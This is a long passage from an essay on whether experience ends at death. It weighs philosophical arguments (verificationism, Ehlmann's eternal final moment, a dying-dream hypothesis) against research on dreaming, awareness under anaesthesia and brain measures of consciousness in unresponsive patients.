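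A person without a body would also have trouble confirming what they see. People normally do this by touching the thing or asking someone. Gresham College's *How might we survive death?* points out that a spirit who seemed to see into the house next door could do neither, having no hands or voice. Flew eventually concluded that if there was a case for personal survival at all, what survived must be "some sort of astral body". *Would Survival Have to be Survival of an Astral Body?* (1975) set out to challenge that conclusion.

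Flew was right that the picture does not settle the matter, but Schlick did not think that meaning depended on pictures. A person can talk sensibly about a friend's voice without being able to recall its sound, or about a ten-dimensional universe without being able to picture one. The two funerals would also differ if the spirit could remember the service afterwards, since it would know who had cried and who had left early. The harder problem Flew raises, which Mr. X also faces, is what makes this spirit the same person as the man in the coffin, and describing what the spirit sees does not solve it.

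Few philosophers now defend the strict verification principle, and its supporters were the first to loosen it. *Logical Positivism* describes the weaker version that Ayer accepted, in which a claim need not be conclusively verifiable if some possible experience would be relevant to its truth. Carnap (1936) asked whether the criterion of meaning should refer to verification, confirmation or testing. Hick's rule was that a sentence states a fact if its truth would make a difference that someone could experience. Survival passes this test because the dead person could experience it. Cessation also passes, although nobody could experience it, because it is the denial of survival.

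So the charge of meaninglessness fails, but little follows about which hypothesis is true. Waiting until you die is a real test, but only the dying person can take it, the only result they could observe is survival, and it is no use to anyone who wants to know beforehand. The remaining dispute is about what would make a survivor the same person and what evidence the living can get.

### "I shall never experience being dead"

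Some people go further and treat the asymmetry as a reason to expect survival. Goethe supposedly said that everyone carries the proof of their own immortality within themselves. The psychologist Jesse Bering, who repeats the remark in Scientific American's *Never Say Die*, takes it to reflect the fact that nobody could ever find out that they had died. The reasoning might go like this:

1. I shall never experience being without experience.
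2. So there will never be a time when I am without experience.
3. So my experience will never end.

The first line is true. A person cannot experience having no experience. But the second line does not follow. The first rules out only a time at which I both have an experience and have none. It allows a time at which I have none, and if experience ends at death, every moment after death is like that. Similarly, a recording ends even though it cannot include the silence after the recorder is switched off.

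Wittgenstein compared a life to the visual field. Our vision is limited, since we cannot see behind our heads, but we do not see an edge with darkness beyond it. Similarly, a person could live for seventy years without ever experiencing the end of their life.

The argument also fails as evidence about whether experience ends at death. Its first line, that I will never experience being without experience, is equally certain whether experience ends or continues, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it supports neither hypothesis.

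People who expect their experience to end sometimes mistakenly imagine death as falling into a black void and staying there. In a passage that Bering quotes, the philosopher Thomas W. Clark objected that this treats nothingness as a condition the dead person is in. A void would be an experience of darkness, but under the cessation hypothesis no one is left to experience anything.

### A last moment that nothing replaces

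Bryon Ehlmann, an emeritus computer scientist, thinks that the missing end does give us a kind of eternity. Ehlmann (2020), in *The Theory of a Natural Eternal Consciousness*, accepts that the brain produces no more experience after death. His argument has three premises:

1. People perceive time only by perceiving events.
2. They are conscious in separate moments, each lasting about a twentieth of a second, and each remains the present moment until the next one replaces it.
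3. They never perceive the change from perceiving time to not perceiving it, as when they fall asleep.

At death, no other moment replaces the last one. Ehlmann concludes that, from the dying person's perspective, this last moment remains the present forever. If you die during a vision of heaven, Ehlmann writes, "you believe you are in heaven, and for all eternity you never know otherwise."

Ehlmann supports this with two everyday examples. A patient counting backwards before an operation gets to 92, then finds herself in the recovery room. A man falls asleep during a film and wakes, startled to find that it has moved on. Ehlmann says that both still believed they were counting or watching until they woke, and that nothing would have changed their minds if they had never woken.

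Nothing would have changed their minds, but a belief can end without another belief replacing it. The patient at 92 stopped thinking about numbers because the drug disrupted the brain activity her thinking depended on, and this could happen without her noticing. Ehlmann infers "she was forever aware of the moment" from "she was never aware that the moment had ended", which is the same mistake as the inference about never experiencing death. This step relies on his second premise, that a moment remains present until the next one replaces it. The premise sounds harmless while moments keep coming, but it assumes that a moment can end only by being replaced.

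His argument would also apply to the start of experience. Nobody perceives their first experience beginning, and no experience came before it. If a last moment lasts for ever because nothing follows it, a first moment should extend back through all past time because nothing precedes it.

Ehlmann insists that the theory is testable. In a 2022 addendum, Ehlmann says that people confirm a general version of it whenever they wake up surprised that a dream is over. He lists several findings that would refute it:

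- People wake from dreams or anaesthesia already aware that the dream had ended or that they had passed out.
- Brain monitoring shows that, before feeling surprised, they had retrieved their last moments from memory, which would mean that consciousness had restarted rather than been on pause.
- Monitoring of dying patients, or reports from survivors, reveals some unknown kind of experience that signals death to the dying person.

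None of these tests would help determine whether a final moment lasts for ever or a twentieth of a second. We would expect the surprise just as much if the last moment had ended and left a memory behind. The second finding would be evidence about how people wake up, but even if they did not use memory, that would not show that the last moment had gone on all night. The third would change only the content of the final moment. Ehlmann himself says that someone who perceived their own death would "forever face the perception of death".

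Some readers objected that a mind presumably loses all its functions at death, as a computer does when the power goes off. Ehlmann replied that a dying person is left believing they are still in their last state, but a computer is not, because computers are not aware of themselves. But the objectors were asking whether a dying person is left believing anything. Ehlmann also calls the result an "end-of-life illusion", and there can be no illusion unless someone has it. Without the word "forever", the theory amounts to the claim that experience stops, plus the reasonable observation that nobody notices it stop.

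### A final dream

Kayış (2026) proposes in *The dying-moment dream hypothesis* that experiences of heaven and hell near death are a last dream made by the failing brain. On this account, lack of oxygen weakens the brain's inhibitory control and cuts off information from the senses, so the brain builds a scene from memories instead. It favours strongly emotional memories, which would give some people comforting scenes and others frightening ones, with religious imagery from their own culture. The brain's timekeeping also fails, so a few eventful seconds may seem endless. The dying person never wakes, so they never learn that it was a dream.

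This hypothesis is a version of dying-brain experience followed by cessation. On this view, the sense of endlessness is part of the dream and stops when the dream does. A person could feel for three seconds that they had been somewhere forever, just as a dreamer can feel that a dream has gone on for days.

Kayış lists findings that would count against it. Dying brains might show only disorganised noise when survivors say they had their experiences. People might describe specific religious figures from traditions they had never encountered. A person's emotional history might be unrelated to whether their near-death experience was pleasant. Most seriously, a patient might identify a hidden picture they could not have seen, or describe an organised experience that investigators could date to a time when the whole brain was silent.

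These predictions could fail, which makes the hypothesis much easier to test than Ehlmann's. But passing the tests would not always favour it over its rivals. Kayış predicts that people with severe trauma or unresolved guilt will have more distressing experiences. Someone who believes that the dead face judgement would also expect the guilty to suffer, so that result would do little to distinguish a dream from a real hell. Differences between cultures are more useful, because they would be surprising if everyone were seeing the same place.

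Kayış also acknowledges that nobody can obtain a report at the point of irreversible death. Applying the hypothesis to people who never recover requires assuming that their brains go through the same process and that it produces experience in them too. Brain recordings can make these assumptions more or less plausible. But the claim that the dream seems endless to people who never wake depends on how survivors, whose own dreams ended, remember experiencing time.

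### Imagining nothing

According to Bering's simulation constraint hypothesis, people make predictable mistakes about death because they try to imagine being dead the way they imagine anything else, by drawing on past experiences. They have no experience of being without experience, so they substitute something they know, such as sleep, darkness or peace. In a 1973 study by Gerald Koocher, children aged 6 to 15 referred to sleeping, feeling peaceful or "being very dizzy" when explaining what happens after death.

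In a study published in 2002, Bering told undergraduates about Richard, who had died instantly when his car hit a utility pole, and asked whether Richard was still thinking about his wife, could still taste his breath mint and wanted to be alive. Most students' answers implied some continuing mental life, which was unsurprising because most believed in an afterlife. But some had indicated that the conscious personality ceases permanently when the body dies. Even in this group, 32% of answers implied that emotions and desires continue after death, and 36% implied the same about states such as remembering and knowing. One student in this group found the questions silly and said that of course Richard knows he is dead, because there is no afterlife and Richard sees that now.

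For a study published in 2004, Bering and David Bjorklund showed 200 children aged 3 to 12 a puppet play in which an alligator eats Baby Mouse. Among the youngest children, 85% said Baby Mouse's brain no longer worked. They also knew he no longer needed food or water. Yet most of them said he was hungry or thirsty, felt better or was still angry with his brother. Older children gave fewer such answers. Bering argues that these answers should become more common with age if children simply learned about the afterlife from adults.

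Culture has some effect. When Bering, Bjorklund and Carlos Hernández Blasi repeated the experiment in Castellón, Spain, the vast majority of 5- and 6-year-olds attributed mental states to the dead mouse, whether they went to a Catholic or a secular school. Older children did so more often if they went to the Catholic school. Paul Harris and Marta Giménez found that 7- to 11-year-olds in Madrid attributed more mental life to a dead grandparent if a priest in the story said she was "with God" than if a doctor said he was "dead and buried".

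The inability to imagine nonexistence may not explain all this. Asking whether Baby Mouse is *still* angry may encourage a young child to treat him as a character in an unfinished story. Bering himself also suggests that people learn as babies that others go on existing when out of sight, and do not easily drop this assumption when someone dies. The Madrid result suggests that the same child can think about death in two ways, depending on who is talking.

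If Bering is even partly right, the popularity of belief in an afterlife is poor evidence for one, because people would tend to believe in it whether or not it existed. The belief could still be true, but we would have to look elsewhere for evidence.

People's failure to imagine their own nonexistence also doesn't show whether experience ends at death, because they would fail either way. There is nothing it is like not to exist, so there is nothing to imagine from the inside. Miguel de Unamuno wrote in 1913 that trying to fill one's consciousness with the absence of consciousness causes "the most tormenting dizziness", but this task is contradictory, like trying to see what a room looks like when nobody is looking. People can easily think about their own nonexistence from the outside, as they do when they make a will.

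### The time before birth

People also treat a lack of memory as a lack of experience when they think about the time before they were born. The Roman poet Lucretius told his readers to look back at the ages before their birth, which were nothing to them, and see a mirror of the time after death. Like Epicurus, he wanted to cure the fear of death. But people also use the comparison as evidence, arguing that because they remember nothing from before they were born, they experienced nothing then and will experience nothing after they die.

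Having no memories from before birth is weak evidence that we had no experiences then. Most adults remember nothing from their first two or three years, though they plainly had experiences during that time. If someone had experiences before birth, in an earlier life or elsewhere, they might have lost those memories too. If people who had such experiences had a 1% chance of remembering them, remembering nothing would have a likelihood ratio of 0.99 and would barely change the odds. A checkable memory of an earlier life would be much stronger evidence, as would a checkable message from the dead.

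There are better reasons than a lack of memories to think that people alive today had no experience in, say, 1750. Their brains did not exist, and nothing in the world of 1750 gives any sign of them. These reasons rest on what we know about brains and experience. But they do not settle what happens after death, because something that has a beginning need not have an end. Many Christians, for example, hold that God creates each soul at or after conception and that it then lives for ever.

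The comparison works better against the idea that one's own absence is unthinkable. I never experienced not existing in 1750, and I cannot imagine from the inside what it was like, but hardly anyone concludes that they must have existed then.

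## No experience or no memory: sleep and anaesthesia

A patient who says she remembers nothing of an operation may have experienced nothing, or she may have been in pain and formed no memory of it. Her answer would be the same either way. Researchers can't question the dead, but they can wake sleepers at a chosen moment, or give patients a way to signal while still under anaesthetic, and then see how much of this the same people remember later.

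### Malcolm and Dennett on dreams

In the 1950s, the American philosopher Norman Malcolm denied the common view that dreams are experiences people have while asleep and sometimes remember. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), his argument began from the idea that anyone who is conscious in any way is, by definition, not sound asleep. Malcolm accepted that people wake up and tell dreams. But he thought that a man who dreams of climbing a mountain no more has the dream's thoughts and feelings in his sleep, just because he dreamed them, than he climbs a mountain in his sleep.

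In the 1950s, researchers discovered REM sleep, named after its rapid eye movements, and proposed using it to tell when people were dreaming and for how long. Malcolm later objected that a person's report on waking was the only criterion of dreaming, and that scientists who relied on eye movements or brain waves had therefore merely changed the meaning of "dreaming".

Thomas Nagel replied that this was a point about how we use the word "experience", and that plenty might still go on in our minds while we dream. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor added that we can be justified in believing something without a conclusive test for it. If assuming that people have experiences in REM sleep best explains their reports, eye movements and behaviour, that is a good reason to accept the assumption. We believe in other people's waking experiences on much the same grounds.

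Daniel Dennett raised a more difficult problem in 1976. Suppose a finished dream enters a person's memory at the moment of waking, like a cassette going into a player. They would clearly remember being chased through a forest, but there would have been nothing it was like to be chased. Dennett allowed only that "it is like something to have dreamed" (quoted in Blackmore, 2004, *A retroselection theory of dreams*).

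Some dreams seem to work this way. In 1861, the French scholar Alfred Maury described a long dream about the French Revolution that ended with his own execution by guillotine. He woke to find that the headboard had fallen on his neck. The plot could hardly have been building towards a headboard that had not yet fallen, so Maury suggested that the whole dream had formed as he woke.

Dennett argued that dream reports cannot help us choose between the cassette theory and the ordinary view, because both predict the same reports. If the cassette theory is right and dreams exist only as memories that appear on waking, a person who dies without waking never has a last dream, and the final vision that Kayış describes could not happen to anyone who stays dead.

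### Signals from sleeping people

Some of the independent evidence Dennett asked for came from lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming and can often control what they do in the dream. Keith Hearne in 1978, and Stephen LaBerge and colleagues in 1981, arranged for lucid dreamers to signal while dreaming. REM sleep paralyses most of the body but not the eyes, so the researchers and volunteers agreed beforehand on a pattern of eye movements, such as right-left-right-left. Electrodes beside the eyes recorded the pattern during sleep, and the volunteers said on waking that they had known they were dreaming and had given the signal.

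Later researchers have used these signals to communicate with lucid dreamers, who can respond to sounds, and to time what they do in their dreams. Some dreamed actions take slightly longer than the same actions do awake, which we would not expect if the whole dream appeared in an instant. In 2018, LaBerge's group found that lucid dreamers' eyes follow a dreamed object smoothly, as they would a real one, whereas people's eyes do not move smoothly when they are only imagining an object.

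The eye signal is a report made at the time, and it is open only to the doubts that apply to any report. A defender of the cassette theory could say that the sleeping brain sent the signal without any experience and added a memory afterwards, but somebody could say the same about a friend waving from across the street.

Most dreams are not lucid, so we still have to assume that ordinary dreams are similar enough to lucid ones. Some support comes from people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who lack the usual paralysis and run or fight in bed. The dreams they describe afterwards often match what they were seen doing. Most philosophers now agree that dreams are experiences, but people may still misremember them.

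### Waking people every twenty minutes

None of this shows how much experience sleepers forget. Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013) investigated this in *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, with seven healthy volunteers over 44 nights in a laboratory. The volunteers had practised at home for two weeks. A computer played a sound every 15 to 30 minutes, whatever stage of sleep they were in, and an investigator asked over an intercom what had last been going through their mind. They could describe it, say they had experienced something but could not remember what, or say there had been nothing.

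The team analysed 741 of these interviews, a few of them with volunteers who were already awake. The volunteers described an experience in 45%, said they had forgotten its content in 33% and reported no experience in 22%. In about 60% of the 406 interviews where they had nothing to describe, they still thought they had been experiencing something. On average, they could describe an experience 96% of the time when awake, 82% in REM sleep, 42% in N2, an intermediate stage of non-REM sleep, and 23% in N3, the deepest stage.

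People who cite such figures can easily leave out the forgotten experiences. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* gives the rate of reported unconsciousness as 58% for N2 and 77% for N3. These figures equal 100% minus 42% and 100% minus 23%, so they appear to count people who had forgotten an experience as having had none.

Some of the volunteers may have been wrong, because a person who wakes from complete unconsciousness might have a vague feeling of having dreamt. The proportion of "nothing" answers can also vary for the same person. One volunteer never gave this answer when woken from non-REM sleep on the first night of a series, but gave it 30% of the time on later nights, after losing sleep. Tiredness may have reduced the volunteer's experience, or made the volunteer too groggy to remember it.

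Later studies have generally found more dreaming in non-REM sleep than earlier ones did. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* reports that, on average across studies from 2000 to 2024, sleepers could describe an experience after 60% of non-REM awakenings and 83% of REM awakenings.

People also forget experiences they had while sleepwalking. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024, *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*) interviewed people straight after episodes of sleepwalking and similar behaviour. The sleepers described an experience after 56% of episodes, had forgotten its content after 25% and reported no experience after 19%. Their behaviour would have looked purposeful in many of these episodes, but an observer could not have told from it what they would report.

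Researchers also can't check the "nothing" answers against a brain recording. Ruby (2020) argues in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* that nobody has found a reliable physiological sign of dreaming, so researchers can learn about it only from reports, except in lucid dreams.

### Is dreamless sleep empty?

In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates tells the jury that death may be like a night of sleep without dreams. The comparison works only if such a night contains no experience, as most people assume. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* quotes a definition by John Searle that makes the same assumption. Searle defines consciousness as the awareness that begins when we wake from a dreamless sleep and continues until we fall asleep again, go into a coma or die. The definition is useful for showing what the word refers to, but it cannot be evidence that experience stops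 at death, because it already assumes so.

In 2016, Jennifer Windt, Tore Nielsen and Evan Thompson challenged the assumption that people are unconscious when they sleep without dreaming. They used "dream" for the feeling of being present in a scene, and pointed out that people who are not dreaming in this sense may still see isolated images, think about tomorrow or feel an ache in the leg. These experiences are fairly uncontroversial because people describe them when woken. The main dispute is whether a sleeper can be conscious without any images, thoughts, sensations or other content.

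Some Indian philosophers have long held that a person can have experience while perceiving nothing and thinking about nothing. *Nothingness Is All There Is* describes this state, *sushupti*, which the Advaita Vedānta and Yoga schools distinguish from both waking and dreaming. On this view, there is something it is like to be in *sushupti*, but a person can find out about it only while entering or leaving it.

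Advaita philosophers argued that people have experiences even in dreamless sleep. People wake up and say, "I slept well and knew nothing." This sounds like a memory, and we can remember only what we experienced. Philosophers of the rival Nyāya school replied that the sleeper infers this from feeling rested and noticing that it is morning. The reply seems right in most cases, since someone can tell from a clock that six hours have passed without having experienced any of them. But it shows only that the remark needn't be a memory, and some people insist that theirs is.

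Their claims are hard to check because they have no content to describe, and someone taught to expect pure awareness may later mistake an ordinary blank for it. They also could not signal with their eyes, because deciding to signal is a thought, and any thought would end the state.

A study published in March 2026, *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, gives a small reason to take the "nothing" answers less literally. Researchers woke people from N2 sleep and asked how deeply they had been sleeping. They thought they had slept more deeply when they had been experiencing something, whether or not they could say what, than when they reported nothing. The researchers suggest that some people who answer "nothing" have had a faint sense of presence or of time passing that the usual question misses. But the result would also fit if those people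 had been fully unconscious and an absorbing dream makes sleep feel deeper afterwards.

We have good evidence, then, that sleep without dreams can contain experience, and much weaker evidence that it can contain experience of nothing.

### Asking during the operation

Anaesthetists have a more urgent reason to care about lost memories, because a patient who feels the surgeon cutting and then forgets has still suffered. The simplest way to improve on a routine interview is to wake people early and question them at once. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave healthy men one of two anaesthetics until they stopped responding, then roused them quickly and interviewed them. Most reported having had experiences of some kind. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, people described dreams or similar experiences in 15 of 18 interviews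 after dexmedetomidine, 5 of 11 after sevoflurane and 4 of 11 after propofol. Nobody described anything happening around them. These interviews covered only people who woke up well enough to talk, and 19 of the 30 volunteers who had sevoflurane are missing from these figures.

These volunteers were not having surgery. Surgical patients often receive a muscle relaxant as well, which paralyses them so that the anaesthetist can pass a breathing tube into the windpipe (intubation). A patient who wakes up at this point cannot move or call out. In the 1970s, Michael Tunstall introduced a way round this, the isolated forearm technique. The University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2* sets out a modern version:

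1. The anaesthetist gives the drugs that should make the patient unconscious.
2. Before giving the muscle relaxant, the team inflates a blood-pressure cuff around one forearm to well above the patient's blood pressure. Blood carrying the relaxant cannot get past it into the hand.
3. The relaxant paralyses the rest of the body.
4. Just before intubation, a researcher says the patient's name and asks for a squeeze of the hand.
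5. Within ten seconds of the tube going in, the researcher gives more commands, such as to squeeze twice if there is pain.
6. The team stimulates a nerve to check that the hand can still move, so that they do not mistake paralysis for unconsciousness.
7. After 20 minutes, the team lets the cuff down.
8. Researchers ask the patient what they remember within a day of the operation and again after a week.

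In 2017, Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues reported the first large international study, *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*. Of 260 adults at six sites, 12 squeezed on command after intubation, and 5 of those 12 signalled that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned later remembered anything from the operation.

The follow-up study focused on younger adults, who had responded more often. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) summarises the results for 338 patients aged 18 to 40 in ten hospitals. About 11% squeezed on command, and about half of these also indicated pain. None of the patients remembered the commands, although one clearly remembered the surgery.

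The differences from what patients say afterwards are enormous. Oxford University Hospitals' *Accidental awareness under general anaesthesia during obstetric surgery more frequent than expected* supplies two of the figures below:

| How the awareness came to light | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients told medical staff without being asked | General anaesthesia, national audit | About 1 in 19,000 |
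| Researchers asked patients afterwards | Women having pregnancy-related surgery | 1 in 256 |
| Patients squeezed on command | Adults at six sites | 12 in 260, or about 1 in 22 |
| Patients squeezed on command | Aged 18 to 40, ten hospitals | 37 in 338, or about 1 in 9 |

The groups are not directly comparable. Women having caesareans often receive lighter anaesthesia, and a squeeze after intubation may reflect only a minute or so of awareness. But these differences could hardly explain the whole gap between 1 in 19,000 and 1 in 9.

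Older studies found even higher rates. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) combined 22 of them, in which 393 of 1,131 patients (35%) responded. Of the 485 patients asked about their memories, 30 had some. In one 1993 study of caesareans, 29 of 30 women responded and none remembered it. Most of the studies were small and of poor quality, and many patients had received light anaesthesia, so 35% is a bad estimate of the response rate in ordinary surgery today.

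The rate also depends on how the anaesthetist gives the drug. In the Sydney study, patients were less likely to respond if they received anaesthetic continuously until intubation. In *Noradrenergic suppression to reduce electroencephalographic arousal after intubation* (2025), Kramer, Payne and colleagues tested 51 patients aged 18 to 40 at one hospital, and only one patient responded.

### Does a squeeze show experience?

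A hand might happen to twitch just after a command, or close in response to any voice. The study of younger adults therefore included nonsense statements as a check. Thirteen patients responded to a command but not to nonsense, and four did the reverse. So some of the squeezes probably meant nothing, but commands had an effect beyond that of sound alone.

Pandit (2025) gives another reason for caution in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*. Patients with an isolated forearm hardly ever use it to attract attention, even during surgery, and usually move only when told to. By contrast, lightly anaesthetised patients who have had no muscle relaxant often jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts, but in two studies of 300 such patients in total, none moved on command.

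Pandit proposes that paralysis itself arouses the brain. When we move, the brain compares its motor commands with the sensations that follow. In a paralysed patient these commands produce no movement, and Pandit thinks this mismatch arouses the cortex enough for the patient to follow an instruction. He admits that he devised the theory to fit the facts and that it does not yet make a testable prediction. The patients in the forearm studies had agreed beforehand to listen for instructions, which might explain the difference more simply.

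Pandit avoids saying whether the squeezes signify consciousness, but it is hard to believe that none of them do. A patient who is asked to squeeze twice only if something hurts has to understand the request and notice whether anything hurts. Tunstall once kept a woman largely awake but paralysed and "conversed" with her through her hand for a whole operation, which Pandit says nobody would now consider wise or ethical. Perhaps a brain could do some of this without experience. Sleepwalkers who report no experience seem to act without it, but they may just have forgotten it.

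If the squeezes show experience, we can also use them to estimate how often people remember it. None of the 37 young adults who responded remembered the commands. In a group that small, the true chance of remembering could still be as high as about 8%. Even at 8%, a patient's later report of remembering nothing would lower the probability that they had been responsive only from 11% to about 10%. Anaesthetists were allowed to deepen the anaesthetic after a squeeze, which may have worsened the memory loss.

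A patient's failure to squeeze is better evidence of absent experience than a later failure to remember, because the researchers asked at the time and made sure that the hand worked. But it is mainly evidence against connected consciousness, since a patient who was dreaming would probably not squeeze either. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a 2026 review, describes how ketamine often leaves people conscious but cut off from their surroundings. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* warns against concluding from the patients who do squeeze that connected consciousness is common among unresponsive patients.

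### From anaesthesia to death

These findings apply most directly to people who are revived after their hearts stop. A survivor remembering nothing is weak evidence that they experienced nothing, for the same reason as in surgical patients. So the many survivors with no memories do little to refute the idea that a failing brain produces a final experience.

We cannot say how little, however. The 8% figure comes from patients who had shown that they were conscious by squeezing a hand. To estimate how often people forget experiences during cardiac arrest, investigators would need a similar group who had signalled during the arrest, after their brains had begun to fail. The cuff technique would not provide one. It works because the muscle relaxant stops the muscles but spares the brain, so protecting one hand from the drug lets the patient answer. When the heart stops, the brain loses its blood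 supply, and a patient who still had some experience might be unable to understand the request or act on it.

Researchers know that people forget dreams and commands because some of them signalled at the time or remembered when woken promptly. These cases are not evidence that experience also occurs when nobody could ever have signalled or remembered. The possibility of forgetting would only explain why there was no evidence of such an experience.

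The gap is even wider for what happens after death, because everyone in these studies had a living brain with blood flowing through it. The results show that experience can occur in more conditions than people remember, including deep sleep and surgical anaesthesia, but the brain is active in all of them. The results therefore do not make it more likely that experience can occur without an active brain. Memory loss is also not needed to explain why the dead report no experiences, because they do not wake up to give a report.

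We can therefore learn less from Socrates' comparison than it seems. People have experiences on some nights they remember as blank, and if they have none on others, their memory is not enough to distinguish the two. To tell whether a sleeper or an unresponsive patient was experiencing anything, we would need to know what their brain was doing and whether that kind of activity produces experience.

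## Brain measures in people who cannot respond, and whether they can show absence

### Imagining tennis

In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a severe head injury. People in this state are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. The team used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that the two tasks increased blood flow in different regions of her brain, much as they did in healthy volunteers.

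Imagining tennis mostly involves brain regions that plan movements, while imagining a walk through a house involves regions that people use to find their way around, so researchers can tell from the scan which of the two someone is doing. Owen's team only had to establish that the woman was doing what they asked, as anaesthetists do when a patient squeezes a hand on command. They did not need a theory of which brain activity produces experience, because her brain activity served as a report that she could give without moving.

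Brains can react to speech automatically, so activity after a request to imagine playing tennis may be only a reaction to the word "tennis". *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who follow commands in the scanner from those who only process language. Researchers therefore ask patients to keep up the imagined activity and repeat it over several minutes, because a passing reaction to a word is unlikely to produce the same pattern. In the first large study, about 10% of vegetative patients could do this.

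### One in four, and many missed

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres. Trained staff examined each patient at the bedside with a standard set of tests. Within a week, each patient also had an fMRI scan, an EEG or both, during which they were asked, for example, to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand. The bedside examiners did not know the fMRI or EEG results.

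Of the 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them in the scanner or on the EEG. The researchers also tested 112 patients who did follow commands at the bedside, which gives some idea of how often these methods miss people:

| Group | Positive on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 28 of 140 (20%) |
| Some signs of awareness, such as following an object with the eyes, but no response to commands | 32 of 101 (32%) |
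| Followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside | 43 of 112 (38%) |
| Healthy volunteers, in several small studies | 70–100% |

The tests missed more than 60% of the patients who could plainly respond. Bodien and colleagues suggest that imagining tennis for minutes takes more memory and concentration than moving a hand once. They also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives, and patients with brain injuries are more alert at some times than at others.

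Among patients whose brains had lost oxygen, usually in a cardiac arrest, 4 of the 45 who were unresponsive at the bedside tested positive (9%), as did 1 of the 12 who responded at the bedside (8%). The numbers are small, but in this group the tests did not distinguish the patients who could follow commands from those who apparently could not. The low rate among the unresponsive patients is therefore weak evidence that few of them were aware.

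The positive results have problems too. Among patients who had both an fMRI scan and an EEG, the two methods agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance, and the proportion of unresponsive patients who tested positive ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. The centres used different tasks and recruited different patients, some of whom had survived for years and had families who brought them to a specialist hospital, so the 25% is a poor estimate of how many unresponsive patients in general would test positive. But a sustained response to the right instruction is hard to explain if the patient understood nothing, so at least some of these 60 people were very probably conscious.

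### The echo of a magnetic pulse

Imagining tennis on request requires a patient to hear, understand and cooperate. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced a measure that requires none of this, the perturbational complexity index. Researchers calculate it as follows:

1. They hold a magnetic coil against the patient's head. A brief pulse from the coil sets off electrical activity in a small patch of the cortex. They repeat this many times and average the responses.
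2. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads over the next 300 milliseconds.
3. Software estimates where in the cortex the signals came from and fills in a grid, with a row for each place and a column for each moment. It enters a 1 wherever the pulse caused significant activity and a 0 everywhere else.
4. A compression algorithm, like those that shrink computer files, measures how much information it takes to describe the grid.
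5. The researchers divide the result by roughly what a random grid with the same proportion of 1s would need, so that the index does not rise just because more of the cortex was active.

The index is based on the idea that any experience combines many details into a single whole, so the brain activity that supports it should be both varied and connected. The grid compresses well if the response to the pulse stays in one spot, because the grid is then nearly empty, or if the whole cortex responds in the same way, because the grid is then repetitive. The index is high only when the response spreads widely and differs from place to place.

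One volunteer had an index of 0.51 while awake. In dreamless sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response and an index of 0.21. A much stronger pulse made most of the cortex respond, but so uniformly that the index was only 0.23. In 32 healthy people, Casali's team measured values from 0.44 to 0.67 during wakefulness, and from 0.12 to 0.31 during non-REM sleep or under any of three anaesthetics. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who were fully aware but could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down, had values from 0.51 to 0.62. One volunteer had an index of 0.46 in REM sleep just before waking and describing a dream, so the index can be high when someone is cut off from their surroundings.

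Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, then used 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious to set a cut-off of 0.31, which classified all of them correctly. However, the team chose the cut-off to fit these same people, and even 150 correct out of 150 is compatible with a true error rate of about 2%.

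They next tested patients who could not communicate. The index was above the cut-off in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients, who show slight or inconsistent signs of awareness, and in 9 of 43 vegetative patients. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020), Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow with the same cut-off. The index exceeded it in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative ones. Six months later, one of these four had begun to show signs of awareness, while two had not improved.

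A low index can also have a technical cause. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, note that the pulse affects the surface of the cortex more than deeper structures and may produce no response in badly damaged tissue. Researchers therefore stimulate several places and use the highest value, but the Moscow researchers could stimulate only one place in half of their patients.

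### Why a positive result is usually stronger

As with reports, false positives weaken a positive result and missed cases weaken a negative one. The methods described so far produce few false positives, but they differ greatly in how many people they miss. Bodien and colleagues detected 38% of the patients who followed commands at the bedside. The two studies of the complexity index together detected 47 of 50 minimally conscious patients, or 94%.

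To compare them, suppose that each test wrongly gives a positive result in 5% of patients who lack the ability in question. Nobody has measured this rate well, so the figure is only for illustration. Starting from a probability of 0.5:

| Test | Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-following on fMRI or EEG | Positive | 7.7 | 0.88 |
| Command-following on fMRI or EEG | Negative | 0.65 | 0.39 |
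| Complexity index | High | 19 | 0.95 |
| Complexity index | Low | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If a patient is asked to imagine playing tennis and a brain scan shows no sign of it, that is weak evidence that the patient cannot follow commands. It is even weaker evidence that the patient has no experience, because someone who is dreaming, deaf or unable to understand speech would also fail the test. A low complexity index looks like much better evidence that experience is absent.

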